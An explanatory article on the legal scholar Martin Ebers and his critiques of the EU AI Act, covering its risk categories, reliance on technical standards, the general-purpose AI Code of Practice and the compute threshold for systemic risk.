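# Martin Ebers on the EU AI Act and liability for AI

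## Who is Martin Ebers, and which EU rules does he write about?

Martin Ebers (born 1970) is a German legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union. He teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia and is president of the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a Berlin-based research network that he co-founded in 2017. Much of his recent writing concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), and the rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Ebers supports regulating AI according to risk, but he argues that the EU does so inconsistently and that private bodies and expert groups end up making choices that the legislature should make.

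### From insurance law to AI

Ebers came to AI from private law, which governs contracts, damages and other dealings between private persons. RAILS's *Curriculum Vitae* for him records a doctorate at Humboldt University of Berlin in 2001, on how life insurers share surpluses, and a habilitation there in 2016. His habilitation, the German qualification for independent university teaching, covers civil law, European private and business law, private insurance law and comparative law. That year he also published a 1,116-page monograph on rights, remedies and sanctions in EU private law. The contributors' notes in Ebers and Navas's *Algorithms and Law* add that he was one of the coordinators of a research project on existing EU consumer law. Lawyers with this training tend to ask who can enforce a new duty and what the injured person gets when somebody breaks it, and Ebers asks both questions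 in his work on AI.

Sources give different titles for Ebers's post at Tartu. RAILS calls him Associate Professor of IT Law on its website. Profile pages at Örebro University and Singapore Management University, both titled *Martin Ebers*, give "Professor of IT Law". The University of Tartu listed him in 2024 as Visiting Professor of Information Technology Law, in a half-time post. The university's listing is probably the most reliable, though it is two years old. The sources do not disagree about his other posts. He is a visiting professor at Örebro in Sweden, a permanent fellow of the Humboldt law faculty and, since 2024, editor-in-chief of the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*.

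RAILS grew out of a meeting in Berlin in early 2017. Its eight founders, seven lawyers and the robotics engineer Sami Haddadin, set it up that August with headquarters in Hannover. According to RAILS's *Who we are*, the society wants to find out where the law on AI and robotics needs to change and to develop concrete recommendations. It wants a legal framework that makes technical development easier while preventing discrimination and protecting democratic principles. The commercial law firms Hengeler Mueller, Taylor Wessing and Baker McKenzie sit on its advisory board, whose job is to bring in problems from practice.

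The society runs conferences, webinars and a blog that Ebers edits with the lawyer Michael Kolain. In 2021 it assessed the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, and in May 2022 it held a conference with KU Leuven on technical standards for AI. In April 2026 RAILS brought We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy, to Berlin. The conference had met in North America since 2012, and this was its first full European edition. Ebers sat on the programme committee.

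Ebers is also based in Örebro, where the Swedish Wallenberg Foundation awarded him a five-year grant in 2022 to study private rule-making for AI. This includes the technical standards, certification, industry codes of conduct and online platforms' terms of service that private organisations write and that shape what AI systems may do. Örebro University's *Private Rule Making and European Governance of AI & Robotics* says such rules can produce uniform requirements, but it also lists the researchers' concerns: too much power in private hands, a lack of democratic control, too little involvement of interest groups, and few ways to have the rules reviewed by a court. The project has two parts, one on standardisation and certification and the other on the procedural safeguards that human rights law requires when platforms moderate content automatically.

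In June 2026 Ebers and the private law scholar Hans Micklitz organised a workshop at Örebro called "The Rule of AI". It included talks on who governs fundamental rights under the AI Act and on how private power shapes the concept of systemic risk.

### The books

Ebers has done much of his work on AI as an editor of books. *Algorithms and Law* (2020), which he edited with Susana Navas, a professor of private law in Barcelona, is a survey for international readers. After a technical introduction, it covers the fields of law that algorithms disrupt, including automated decisions under data protection law, liability for robots, high-frequency trading and copyright. The book followed a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics that set lawyers debating whether robots should have their own legal personality. In a review of the book, *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law*,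 De Elizalde (2022) described a later return to traditional legal thinking, which holds that existing law can cope with AI if legislators adapt it. He called the collection "an important milestone in this direction".

In the same year Ebers co-edited the *Rechtshandbuch Künstliche Intelligenz und Robotik*, a German reference work on AI and robotics law for practising lawyers. *Contracting and Contract Law in the Age of AI* (2022), which he edited with Cristina Poncibò and Mimi Zou, covers AI in contract law, his own field.

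Ebers and Marta Cantero Gamito edited *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms* (2021) and wrote its introduction. The title gives the book's two subjects. Algorithmic governance means using software to make or prepare decisions about people, as when a tax office uses it to pick out suspicious returns. Governance of algorithms means the rules for such software. The chapters examine how well existing law deals with particular cases, including British police software that estimates whether an arrested person will offend again, microchips implanted in employees, and surgical robots.

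His largest editorial work on technology is the *Legal Tech Stichwortkommentar* (2023), a 1,418-page commentary on legal tech (software that does or supports legal work). German commentaries usually follow a statute article by article, but a *Stichwortkommentar* is arranged by keyword, which suits a subject spread across many statutes.

Ebers's writing on AI in legal practice is largely about professional regulation. Many countries restrict who may give legal advice, so a chatbot that answers a legal question may fall under rules made for lawyers. Örebro University lists two chapters by him on language models and legal services, one of them "LawGPT" (2025), along with a global report on AI in legal practice (2024) and an article on what the AI Act means for courts and other judicial authorities (2025). He states his public position most plainly in the headline of a 2025 newspaper piece with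 Benedikt Quarch: the AI Act requires people to build up their AI skills. According to RAILS, he also advises legal tech companies, so he takes part in the market whose rules he writes about.

### The starting framework

Ebers's later criticism starts from the framework in "Regulating AI and Robotics: Ethical and Legal Challenges", the second chapter of *Algorithms and Law*. In that chapter, he identifies four features of AI that strain existing law.

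One is complexity and connectivity. A robot or an AI service combines hardware, software and data from several firms and exchanges information with other systems, so it can be hard to tell whose part failed after an accident. Another is the move from causation to correlation. A bank's scoring model may give an applicant a lower score because people who resemble her have defaulted, although nobody has shown that the resemblance affects repayment. Courts and authorities normally want a reason that applies to the person in front of them.

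The third feature on his list is autonomy. A system that keeps learning can behave in ways its programmers did not foresee. This is hard to reconcile with negligence law, because negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen. The last feature is opacity, or the "black box" problem. An observer can see the system's inputs and outputs but cannot reconstruct what happened in between. As De Elizalde notes, this conflicts with the law's requirement that decisions be transparent and reasoned.

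Existing rules cover some of this, but with gaps. Cantero Gamito and Ebers (2020), in *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms*, give the example of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits certain fully automated decisions about people. The prohibition does not apply to most decisions that an algorithm prepares, because a human still takes some part in them.

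Ebers ends the chapter on regulating AI by considering whether ethics or law should govern AI, whether legislators should pass one general law or separate rules for each sector, and whether they should act at global, international, national or regional level. He adds questions to help decide whether a new rule is needed, and calls for regulation that leaves room for innovation. On the choice between general and sectoral rules, Ebers and Navas write in the preface that no single solution fits every case, so policy makers should examine each sector and application separately, weigh the risks and legal interests involved, and avoid regulating too early. Ebers (2019) also urged caution in *Regulating AI and Robotics*, an early version of the chapter, asking for "a more precise inventory of the concrete ethical and legal challenges" before anyone proposed solutions.

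The four features cause problems in nearly every field of law at once, which seems to favor general rules over a sector-by-sector method. That method also takes time, during which people have only the old law to rely on. Ebers's emphasis had shifted somewhat by October 2020, when his introduction with Cantero Gamito appeared. They wrote that soft law, meaning ethical guidelines and voluntary commitments, "will not suffice", because it binds nobody and is often too abstract to guide anyone. They granted that waiting may suit a fast-moving technology, but said that possible violations of fundamental rights called for earlier action.

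They therefore welcomed the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which proposed binding duties for "high-risk" AI only. Such a law is general but can still treat applications differently, which goes some way towards what Ebers had asked for. They supported it on the condition that the law define high risk clearly, and objected that the White Paper did not. It classed an application as high-risk if both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks, then allowed exceptions for uses that were risky in any sector, such as recruitment, without saying how far the exceptions went. They also wanted to know which values would guide the bodies that write technical standards.

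### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, which came out of these plans, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as the German regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*. The legislators derived four risk levels from this definition. Two official overviews, the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* and the European Commission's *AI Act*, illustrate the levels with everyday uses.

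| Risk level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring of people | Ban |
| High | Software that sorts job applications | Strict requirements, including testing, transparency and human supervision |
| Limited | Chatbot | Duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filter | No duties under the AI Act |

These levels depend on how a system is used, and a large language model has many uses, such as drafting letters, sorting applications or writing software. The AI Act therefore has a separate tier for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. All providers, the firms that develop these models and put them on the market, must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic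 risk", have further duties, such as evaluating the model and assessing its risks. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm to the EU market or society, for instance through cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It also supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use.

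In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) reported that researchers were concerned that strong reliance on national authorities could make enforcement uneven. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for member states to name their national contact points, the Commission's list had entries for only eight of the 27 states.

Some of the AI Act's rules do not apply yet. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, takes effect in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. For stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, the new date is 2 December 2027.

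The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm. SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes the Act's approach as one of product safety: firms must meet preventive requirements, and authorities can demand documents, examine systems and impose fines. These fines don't compensate people who are harmed. If a surgical robot injures a patient, the authority decides whether the maker met its safety duties, but the patient has to use liability law to seek compensation. A fault-based claim normally requires the patient to show intent or negligence, while product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. New EU rules on product liability apply from 9 December 2026. Cantero Gamito and Ebers noted in 2020 that opacity makes both regulation and liability harder to enforce, because an authority that cannot trace a decision cannot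 check whether it was lawful, and the person harmed may be unable to prove what went wrong.

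## What did Ebers want changed in the 2021 proposal, and who does he think should write the detailed rules?

Six months after the Commission published its draft, Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the draft "generally well designed" and its risk-based approach the most practical. The other authors were Frank Rosenkranz, Hannah Ruschemeier and Björn Steinrötter, all members of RAILS. The five authors' main complaints were that the definition of AI was too broad, the bans were too narrow, providers largely checked themselves, and people affected by a breach had no remedy.

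### The 2021 assessment

The five authors read the definition as covering almost every computer program, including software that only follows rules a programmer wrote in advance. They could accept this for the bans, because a manipulative system violates the same rights whether it learns from data or follows fixed rules. They thought it was too broad for the high-risk duties, because the Commission had justified those duties by features of machine learning, such as opacity and dependence on data, which simple programs lack or have only in part. The definition in the final AI Act is narrower. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

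Ebers and colleagues thought the bans were too narrow. The 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities but not by companies. Its ban on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database, applied only to law enforcement, and it still let the police search for suspects in offences that carry three years in prison or more. Ebers and colleagues expected ordinary police work to meet that condition regularly. They wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces that would apply to companies too. They also wanted bans on systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, or that read their emotions.

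Even so, they did not want the Commission to add bans by delegated act, a type of Commission rule that can amend non-essential parts of a law. They argued that a total ban has such far-reaching consequences that only the legislature should impose one. They accepted delegated acts for the list of high-risk uses, as long as the public had a say in changes to it.

They objected to self-checking for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. For most of these, the provider alone would decide whether its software counted as AI, whether it was likely to cause harm and how to meet the requirements. The authors asked the Commission to consider independent checks before sale for at least some systems. As a warning, they cited 400,000 defective breast implants that had carried the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The example does not quite fit their argument because,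 by their own account, an outside body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the implants, which suggests that external certification can fail too. The final AI Act kept self-assessment for most stand-alone systems.

Some of their other demands would have eased providers' obligations. They thought the fifteen-day deadline for reporting serious incidents was too short. They also opposed giving authorities full access to training data and source code, because the data may be spread over many devices and the code may be a trade secret. They suggested that authorities test the systems instead. The final law kept the fifteen-day deadline and lets authorities have this access under certain conditions.

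The table compares seven of their demands with the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The 2021 proposal used the word "user" for what the final law calls a "deployer".

| Demand in 2021 | Final AI Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt academic research | Article 2 exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research | Largely |
| Drop the demand for error-free data | Article 10 asks for data free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Largely |
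| Address social scoring by companies | Article 5 bans it for public and private bodies | Yes |
| Ban biometric identification in public spaces for everyone | Article 5 bans only real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions | Mostly not |
| Explain AI-based decisions to the people affected | Article 86 gives a right to an explanation for many high-risk uses | Partly |
| Make users assess the impact of high-risk systems | Article 27 obliges public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Partly |
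| Let affected people complain and sue | Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority; the Act creates no individual right to sue | Partly |

These matches do not show that RAILS influenced the law, because data protection authorities and other academics, whom the five authors cite, were asking for some of the same changes.

### Explaining AI decisions

The demand for explanations comes from explainable AI, a subject on which Ebers has also published separately. The terms are hard to define, but interpretability usually means how far a person can make sense of a system's output, while an explanation gives the reasons for a particular output. For example, a loan officer may know that a score of 40 signals a high risk of default without knowing why this applicant scored 40.

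Article 13 of the 2021 proposal required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output. Ebers and colleagues pointed out that the policy documents leading up to the proposal had all focused on explainability. The Commission had switched to interpretability without defining it or relating it to the earlier term. Each provider could therefore decide how to make its system interpretable, and had to demonstrate compliance only if an authority asked. The duty was also too narrow, because the provider owed transparency to a bank using the system, for example, but nobody owed it to the loan applicant.

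Article 86 of the final law partly fills that gap. It lets people demand a clear explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on one of the listed stand-alone high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which is less than explaining how the model reached its result. The right probably has little practical effect before 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the provisions that classify such systems as high-risk.

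Meanwhile the EU Court of Justice has read more protection into the GDPR. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. This narrows the gap that Cantero Gamito and Ebers had found in Article 22 for decisions that an algorithm only prepares. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

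An applicant can now learn much more than under the 2021 proposal. But Article 13 is still general, and the question of how interpretable a provider must make its system is still left to technical standards.

### Standards as private rule-making

In *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers argues that this reliance on standards hands legislative choices to private bodies. The 2021 proposal required representative training data so that a system would not become a source of unlawful discrimination, but it did not state which biases mattered or how to reduce them. A provider of recruitment software, for example, therefore needs a test for bias, and there are several. Software that passes one test, such as treating similar applicants alike, can fail another, such as selecting men and women at similar rates.

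The Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to turn the legal requirement into a harmonised standard, and one of their committees chooses the test. The Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise. For most stand-alone systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

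Standards are formally voluntary, but Ebers concludes that they have nearly the same effect as legal norms, because member states must accept systems that meet them. A state that imposes extra requirements on such systems risks an infringement action. In the recruitment example, the committee would in effect decide what equal treatment means.

Ebers finds little control over such a committee. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard but have no binding veto, and according to the Commission's own 2016 guide to EU product rules, public authorities do not systematically check what standards contain. Consumer associations and civil society groups may comment but not vote. They must pay fees and travel costs to take part, often for years, and most have no experience of standardisation. If CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard, the European groups lose even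 their chance to comment. Ebers expected EU judges to review at most the Commission's decision to publish the reference, and then mainly for formal errors.

Ebers thinks the legislature should settle the basic questions in binding law after a public debate: which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit, how providers must reduce bias, how transparent systems must be and how to explain their decisions. Standards bodies would then work out the details for particular applications. He also suggests reforming these bodies by giving societal groups votes, rights of appeal, seats in technical committees and free access to the standards for non-commercial purposes.

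He does not fully address a problem with this approach. One of his practical objections to standards is that AI changes so fast that they may soon be obsolete, but a statute is usually harder to amend than a standard. He would have to answer that the basic choices go out of date more slowly than the technical details. That seems plausible for a rule on who is owed an explanation, but less so for a rule on how to measure bias in a system that nobody has built yet. Legislators did not take his advice. Articles 10 and 13 of the final law are still broad, and although Article 40 calls for balanced representation in standardisation, it gives societal groups no vote.

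The EU Court has moved partly towards Ebers's position. It had already held in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it could interpret them. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a case about how to measure cigarette emissions, the Court held that standards which a law makes mandatory bind the general public only after publication in the Official Journal. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for the text of four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. This supports Ebers's demand for free access, but neither of the later judgments reviewed the substance of a standard, so his point about weak judicial control largely stands.

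Ebers also rightly questioned the timetable. The Commission had assumed that a large set of AI standards could be ready in 2024 or 2025, and he wondered whether this was realistic. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council were still citing "the delayed preparation of standards" as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they postponed the rules until August 2028. They told the Commission to request further standards, and did not write the missing detail into the law themselves. The new standards would help makers of these products comply with the AI Act and the rules for their sector together.

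### The Code of Practice

For GPAI models, the legislature chose a Code of Practice as a quicker instrument to fill the gap until standards exist. The Commission's AI Office organised the process and independent experts wrote the text. Ebers criticised the third draft in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on Verfassungsblog in April 2025.

Ebers's complaint about procedure follows from his work on standards. A regulation governs how CEN and CENELEC write standards, but the Code had only Article 56 of the AI Act, which in his view vaguely authorises the AI Office to invite stakeholders. The result was a consultation of nearly 1,000 participants on a very tight schedule, led by academics, many of whom had no legal training or experience of standardisation. He objected that no procedural rules bound them, though he did not doubt their technical expertise.

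Between drafts, the experts writing the rules met the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act and the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Ebers therefore goes too far when he writes that the drafting took place without input from Parliament. But the meetings gave neither body a vote, and the experts could adopt rules that many participants rejected because, unlike a standards committee, they did not need consensus.

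His other complaint was that the draft contained duties with no basis in the AI Act, which made it a "Trojan horse" for changing the law. He gave three examples:

- Providers of models with systemic risk would have to obtain external risk assessments before release. The Act requires them to evaluate their models and to test them adversarially, that is, by trying to make them fail.
- Providers would have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected content had been collected by a crawler that obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website tells such programs what they may not copy.
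- Providers would have to reduce the risk that AI systems built on their models repeatedly produce infringing content, and prohibit such uses in their terms.

The question of external evaluators is less clear-cut than Ebers suggests. Recital 114 of the AI Act mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so the legislature had outside testing in mind as an option, which the draft turned into a commitment. Ebers's objection to this is consistent with his 2021 request for independent checks, because in 2021 he was addressing the legislature, and in 2025 he wrote that the issue was not whether the new requirements were reasonable.

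The final Code of July 2025 dropped one of the three duties, so providers no longer have to check how third-party datasets were collected, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. The law firm sees this as a blind spot because a provider can now buy a dataset without asking detailed questions about its origin.

The duty on infringing outputs became stricter. According to COMMUNIA (2025), signatories must now use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, whereas the earlier draft referred to reducing a risk. Open-source providers do not have to prohibit infringing uses in their licences, but they must warn users about such uses.

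The requirement to use external evaluators also stayed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the provider has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

### Does the Code have the legal force Ebers gave it?

Ebers's argument depends partly on the Code's legal weight. He wrote that compliance with an approved Code creates a presumption of conformity, as a harmonised standard does, and cited the second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but those sentences cover only standards. The sentences before them allow providers to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a standard is published. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* makes the same distinction. A provider can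 therefore use a code to help show compliance, but only a standard shifts the burden to whoever disputes that compliance.

Like Ebers, *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written before the third draft, treats adherence to an adequate code as a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council have since ruled this out, stating in the Omnibus that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

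The difference is smaller in practice. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission can also take commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, which run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. So Ebers's more modest claim, that the Code will shape how the Commission interprets and enforces the law, still holds.

Ebers expected the Commission to approve the Code by implementing act, a type of Commission rule that may carry out a law but not amend or supplement it. His constitutional argument was that if the Code added duties, approving it this way would exceed the Commission's powers. Instead of adopting an implementing act, the Commission published an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool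 for compliance* reports. The AI Board made its own assessment. The Omnibus has since abolished the power to approve codes by implementing act.

The overreach that Ebers warned of therefore never happened, but his underlying concern about control may be even stronger now. Member state representatives vote on an implementing act of this kind and the EU courts can annul it, whereas the EU treaties exclude opinions from actions for annulment. Judges do look at an act's effects as well as its name, however, and one could argue that this opinion has legal effects because it allows signatories to rely on the Code.

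### The case for the Code

The Code's defenders judge it mainly by its content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names nine drafters, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apparently by the drafters, acknowledges difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but calls the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the outside evaluations as an answer to longstanding concerns about companies, and welcomes the requirement to publish summaries of safety reports. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, sees the Code as a necessary step because the Act's duties for general-purpose models are vague.

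Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also defends the process, describing the drafting as transparent, inclusive and a model other governments can learn from. But it reports that some civil society groups accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving American technology companies privileged access, and that others found the pace and the technical knowledge required a barrier to taking part. Ebers had found much the same obstacles in the standards bodies. Openness to comments does not meet his objection, because he wanted procedural rules and decisions by bodies with a democratic mandate.

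*The AI Act's GPAI Code* replies more directly to the charge of overreach. It argues that a code may contain commitments that go beyond the law because no company has to sign it. A company that promises more than the AI Act requires does not change the Act for anyone else. But the article adds the condition that the Commission should keep these extra commitments separate from the legal duties and not punish signatories for missing them. Ebers's objection would become much harder to dismiss if the Commission fined a signatory that had evaluated its model properly but had not used an outside evaluator.

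## Why does Ebers say the AI Act is not truly risk-based?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) agrees with the EU that stricter rules should apply where the risk is higher, but argues that several of the AI Act's main provisions do not follow this principle. In his view, they regulate too much in some areas and too little in others.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association whose members include Google and Meta, commissioned the study. The association's press release, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), calls the study independent. In the working paper, Ebers thanks the association for its support and writes that his views reflect "the author's own expertise". The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* accepted a shorter version.

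The funding is a reason to read Ebers's passages on GPAI models with some care, because Google and Meta develop such models. But it does not explain his whole argument, since he had already called the definition of AI too broad in 2021 and also criticizes parts of the Act as too lenient.

### What a risk-based law would need

Regulators can pursue different goals when they regulate risk. Ebers takes a list from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese: they can try to eliminate risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance the reduction against its cost. He places the AI Act in the balancing group, because its recitals invoke proportionality, the treaty principle that EU action must not go further than its aims require. From this he derives five criteria:

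- Lawmakers weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, and count what society loses by not using it.
- They regulate the risks of applications and not the technology itself ("technology neutrality").
- They classify risks on empirical evidence and by a clear method.
- They fit the burden to the risk that a particular system poses when people use it for a particular purpose.
- They keep checking their classification and correct it when it turns out to be wrong.

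Whether the Act should weigh benefits depends heavily on which goal one reads into it. A legislature that only wants to reduce risk to an acceptable level need not consider the benefits to society. Article 9 supports this reading because it requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable". The recitals support Ebers, but part of his verdict depends on the standard he chose.

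### Rights against benefits

Ebers's most basic objection is that the Act uses a risk-based method to protect fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to harmonise human rights protection, so it relied on its power to remove trade barriers in the internal market. He expects a law with that purpose to protect rights poorly. He also agrees with Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, two scholars of regulation, that one cannot simply rank rights violations from trivial to serious. He thinks an activity is either lawful or unlawful. Risk analysis also adds up effects across society, so a small gain for many people can hide a severe harm to one of them.

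He then objects that the Act contains no proper weighing of risks and benefits. In medicine, for example, some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, are much more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer may justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, and Ebers thinks opacity can be such a risk. The AI Act applies to the same device and requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, but it doesn't make clear whether higher accuracy can justify less transparency.

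These two objections are hard to reconcile. If rights are not negotiable, an employer's savings from discriminatory recruitment software should not count. Yet Ebers wants the Commission to weigh economic and social benefits for Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, and most of those uses are listed largely because they threaten rights.

Ebers could answer that rights set a minimum and that the weighing starts above it. That position is workable, but he does not set it out. It would also weaken his contrast between rights and risk, because EU law allows proportionate limits on most rights, and a court often has to weigh interests before it can say whether somebody has violated one.

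### Evidence and fixed categories

Ebers doubts that evidence shaped the risk categories. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and in some areas its proposal departed from what respondents agreed on. The Commission also admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states later added bans and high-risk areas with little or no explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

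The word "arbitrary" is too strong. The Commission explained that evidence was scarce partly because nobody was monitoring AI systematically, and waiting for better data would have left people without protection. Ebers himself had argued in 2020, with Cantero Gamito, that possible violations of fundamental rights called for early action. Article 7 lists criteria for changing Annex III, such as whether a use has already caused harm and whether people can reverse its results. Ebers is more convincing in his narrower complaint that neither the recitals nor the accompanying documents explain how lawmakers applied these criteria to the original list.

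He also objects to having a fixed list of high-risk uses. A tool that finds duplicates among job applications can fall under the list in Annex III simply because employers use it in recruitment. Article 6(3) lets the provider show that the tool performs only a narrow procedural task and is therefore not high-risk, but the provider has to document this. Ebers thinks the provider should not bear that burden of proof.

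A robot that chats with elderly people in care, or an app that gives nutrition advice and stores the user's pulse, is exempt from most duties unless it counts as a medical device. Ebers would prefer to assess the concrete risk case by case. But before a product goes on sale, the provider would usually have to make that assessment, and in 2021 he and his co-authors had objected to leaving so many judgments to providers. A list is cruder, but it lets companies know in advance which duties apply to them.

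Some of his other examples are weaker. He finds it odd that the Act leaves out killer robots, self-driving cars, and systems that firms develop in the EU to help foreign dictators or hackers. But lawmakers left vehicles to separate laws, which are to adopt the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ebers also concedes in a footnote that excluding systems used only abroad seems justified in a law about the internal market.

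### Predictable software

Ebers still thinks the final definition of AI covers almost all software, because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and requires only that a system "may" adapt after release. This is an overstatement, because the Act excludes software that merely executes human-written rules. But he is right that the definition includes some predictable logic- and knowledge-based systems, and that their providers face duties designed mainly for machine learning.

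Ebers therefore wants different burdens for different designs. This seems to contradict technology neutrality, which he invokes against the rules for GPAI models. His defence would be that neutrality means equal treatment for technologies with equivalent effects, and that unpredictable software has different effects. That argument supports duties that deal with unpredictability, such as monitoring a system after its sale, but it is less convincing for harms that unpredictability doesn't cause. A fixed formula that wrongly refuses someone a benefit does as much damage as one learned from data.

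Ebers acknowledges that the Act already makes some of these distinctions. Its rules on training data apply only to systems that developers train with data, and human oversight must match the system's autonomy. He thinks Commission guidelines could make the others.

### Overlapping laws and authorities

The AI Act applies on top of older EU laws, so Ebers expects companies to face double burdens. The GDPR and the AI Act both provide for human involvement and explanations, but under different conditions. The Medical Device Regulation defines terms such as "importer" and "putting into service" differently from the AI Act, and neither law includes a rule on which one prevails. For machinery, one law requires a record of safety-related decisions, while the other requires a log of events over the system's whole lifetime.

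Several authorities may also supervise the same use of AI. Ebers warns that, in the worst case, two of them could fine a company for the same facts. He cites a count of more than 100 digital laws and proposals as well as 66 enforcement agencies and other bodies in the EU.

Ebers's point that the AI Act overlaps with other laws is probably his strongest practical one, because it doesn't depend on any theory of risk. But not every overlap is a defect. The GDPR protects people whose data a company processes, while the AI Act's transparency rule for high-risk systems mainly helps the businesses that use them. Merging the two could leave one of these groups worse off.

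### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Ebers infers that the provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model cannot foresee the concrete risks, because the model has no single use. He accepts that all GPAI providers should give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models, but considers some of their other duties excessive. For instance, he sees little sense in requiring them to describe methods to detect bias, because bias depends on context. He mentions Google's Gemini, which produced images of black Vikings and female popes. He also sees no link between the duty to adopt a copyright policy and the risks the Act addresses. That is doubtful, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property.

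Ebers mainly objects to the Act's concept of "systemic risk". The Act generally defines risk by probability and severity, but systemic risk depends on a significant impact on the EU market or on society as a whole. Ebers argues that nobody can quantify such an impact in the same way, and that regulating it "has nothing in common" with risk-based regulation.

The definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk" are closer than Ebers suggests. Systemic risk includes negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which is a rough test of probability, and large-scale impact is a form of severity. The main difficulty is a lack of data, because many of the feared events, such as a biological attack planned with AI, have rarely or never happened. Ebers asked that the Code of Practice at least specify which risks providers must assess. The final Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological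 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A model falls into the systemic-risk group if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes this when the developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it. Ebers has three reasons for doubting this threshold:

- Risk also depends on the context of use, the model's architecture and the quality of its training.
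- Models that needed less computation can be just as risky, and some outperform larger ones.
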